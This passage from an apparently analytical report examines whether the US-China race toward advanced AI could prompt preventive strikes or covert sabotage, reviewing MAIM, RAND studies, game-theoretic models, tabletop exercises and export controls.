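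James Fearon thinks the stakes are smaller than MAIM assumes. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a state safely destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or stop all its missiles. Nobody could test such an operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. A nuclear power that lost the AI race would still be safe from invasion. If that reduced its loss from 100 to 25, the 16% in the table would fall to 4%.

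Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Neither side can prove its case. But as Mueller points out, even if Fearon is right, a government could attack because it believes otherwise. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns in the same volume that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

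Sarah Kreps, also in that volume, worries less about the moment of success than about the long period before it, when neither side knows what the other can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten this period. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, the risk of an attack is spread over years rather than peaking just before the milestone.

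A laggard might also prefer stealing from the leader to attacking it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably copy a leading American model if it wanted to, which would keep it in the race without a strike. The defender of MAIM who replied to them says theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap, but this report's definition excludes it. A laggard gains less by setting the leader back when the leader is easier to steal from.

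### The moment a leader starts to protect itself

The table suggests that the timing of a strike depends on when the leader starts to protect its programme, and has little to do with its research. If a government puts the risk of war at 7%, and its rival's programme is halfway to the milestone and still exposed, a strike is worthwhile and will stay worthwhile until the programme is protected. But if the rival begins to move its equipment underground, the government has to strike before the move is finished or lose its chance. Israel faced a similar deadline in 1981, when it believed that it could not bomb the Iraqi reactor once the reactor was running.

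MAIM's supporters accept this logic. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that a country could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. The trigger would then be construction, which is far easier to see than research progress.

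Many of the critics recommend what MAIM is meant to avoid. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is intended to prevent disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win it.

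Mazarr's plan also centres on resilience. He would hide, disperse and fortify AI facilities, and have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, peace lasted because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM both would constantly be preparing to strike first.

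Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version, in which the United States would also conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this plan risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. A trailing rival would find it the most alarming of these plans because it would keep open the possibility of an American victory.

Protection makes a strike less attractive once it is in place, so the danger is greatest while the leader is still building it. A leader could reduce that danger by starting early, while its programme still looks far from the milestone and rivals have little reason to risk a war. But Hendrycks and Khoja note that protecting AI development properly would take a lot of time and effort and make it less competitive. Leaders in a close race are therefore likely to put it off, and may end up building it near the milestone,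 when rivals have the most reason to strike.

### The winner may be the more likely attacker

The most direct study of whether the AI race could lead to war is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They set out the conditions that create pressure for a preventive attack and apply them to three scenarios. They draw on the work of Fearon, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe described earlier, and conclude that the probability of war is low. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

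More surprisingly, they also conclude that a preventive war seems more likely to start because a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than because a rival wants to prevent one. The state that has already passed the milestone is then more likely to attack the laggard than the other way round.

A likely reason is that the winner would have less to fear from a war. Suppose losing its monopoly would cost the winner 50, half of what a rival's dominance would cost the laggard, and its new AI-designed defences would cut its losses in a war from 400 to 100. If the laggard is 80% likely to catch up and a strike would prevent this 80% of the time, the winner should accept up to a 32% risk of war, compared with at most 16% for a laggard in the table. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still threaten everyone, war would still cost the winner 400, and its limit would be only 8%.

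Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria fit this pattern, since both countries were far behind Israel. In the AI race, the leader may even strike before it reaches the milestone. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack as soon as it believes the race is nearly over. A leader that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause early or mistaken attacks, but say the race itself creates this danger, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This defends their proposal, but it also means governments could easily strike at the wrong time.

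Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war. A state could sabotage a rival's AI programme without starting a war, so sabotage may be considerably more likely than that estimate suggests. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone advising a government therefore faces a dilemma, because convincing its leaders that AI will be decisive also gives them a reason to attack.

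### Sabotage in game models

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage as an explicit choice for the United States and China. In its first model, a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by sabotaging the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage.

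The following payoffs, which are not Root's, show how this works.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 2, China 12 |
| **United States sabotages** | United States 12, China 2 | 4 each |

The United States gains 2 by sabotaging whether or not China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 4 instead of 10.

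This game has only one round, so it can't show whether sabotage comes early or late, and neither side starts out ahead. Root then adds powerful new weapons that arrive with AGI, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible in the final version, where both countries face growing risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

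Repetition doesn't help here, although it often makes cooperation easier. For example, if the game above has a fixed chance of continuing after each round, both sides can agree to hold back until one of them cheats. A side that cheats gains 2 at once but loses 6 in every later round, so the agreement holds if the chance of another round is at least 25%.

An approaching milestone can undo this restraint. If both sides know that the chance of another round will fall below 25% in, say, the tenth round and stay there, they will both sabotage from then on. In the ninth round they have no future cooperation left to protect, so they sabotage then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so a milestone with a predictable date can cause sabotage from the first round. If nobody knows the date, restraint may last longer.

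Under these payoffs, a state can sabotage its rival every year and give up little each time, which is closer to a series of covert slowdowns than to a single missile strike. The result is consistent with the earlier small race, in which slowdowns were most worthwhile at the start and a setback that required giving up a lot was better saved for later.

Other RAND models leave sabotage out. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the competitors choose only whether to speed up, so the model can explain a dangerous race but not an attack. A RAND report from February 2026 models two competing economies to find out when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. The report warns that a government that gets this wrong might overreact to a lead that would soon have disappeared, or ignore one that will last. A laggard that attacks in the first case risks an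 unnecessary war.

### What players do in war games

Simulations give some support for the idea of a late strike. Intelligence Rising is a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers have become more worried about this.

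MIRI's essay describes a different pattern in tabletop exercises about the AI race, where the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other covertly and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay's author had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, but says the sample was small.

The two accounts are compatible, since teams may use mild sabotage throughout and turn to force only when they are about to lose. But players know that the game will end in a few hours and that nobody will die, so they probably attack more readily than real governments would. The designers also tell them that transformative AI is coming, whereas a real government would have to be convinced.

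In a series of RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised on how the American government should respond to signs of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response needn't be an attack, but a government that skips its usual checks is more likely to act on a false alarm.

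### What governments have done so far

Governments have so far done very little of what MAIM predicts. In April 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, there was no sign of threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China yet sees the race in MAIM's terms. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

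Hendrycks and Khoja believe this will change. They say that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake, and that attitudes will shift as the dangers become clear. Covert sabotage may also have gone unnoticed, so the absence of public cases is better evidence against open attacks than against hidden ones.

Export controls may be the best real example of disruption in the AI race. When a government stops its companies from selling advanced chips to a rival, those companies lose sales and the rival's progress slows. The controls are legal and open, and the country that imposed them believed it was ahead. They began years before anyone had automated AI research, when a slowdown has the most time to take effect.

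Iran reportedly struck Amazon data centres in March 2026, which shows that data centres can become targets in a conflict. But Iran is not a leading competitor in AI, and such facilities also serve banks, shops and public services. The strikes therefore don't show that a government would start a conflict to keep a rival from reaching a milestone in AI research.
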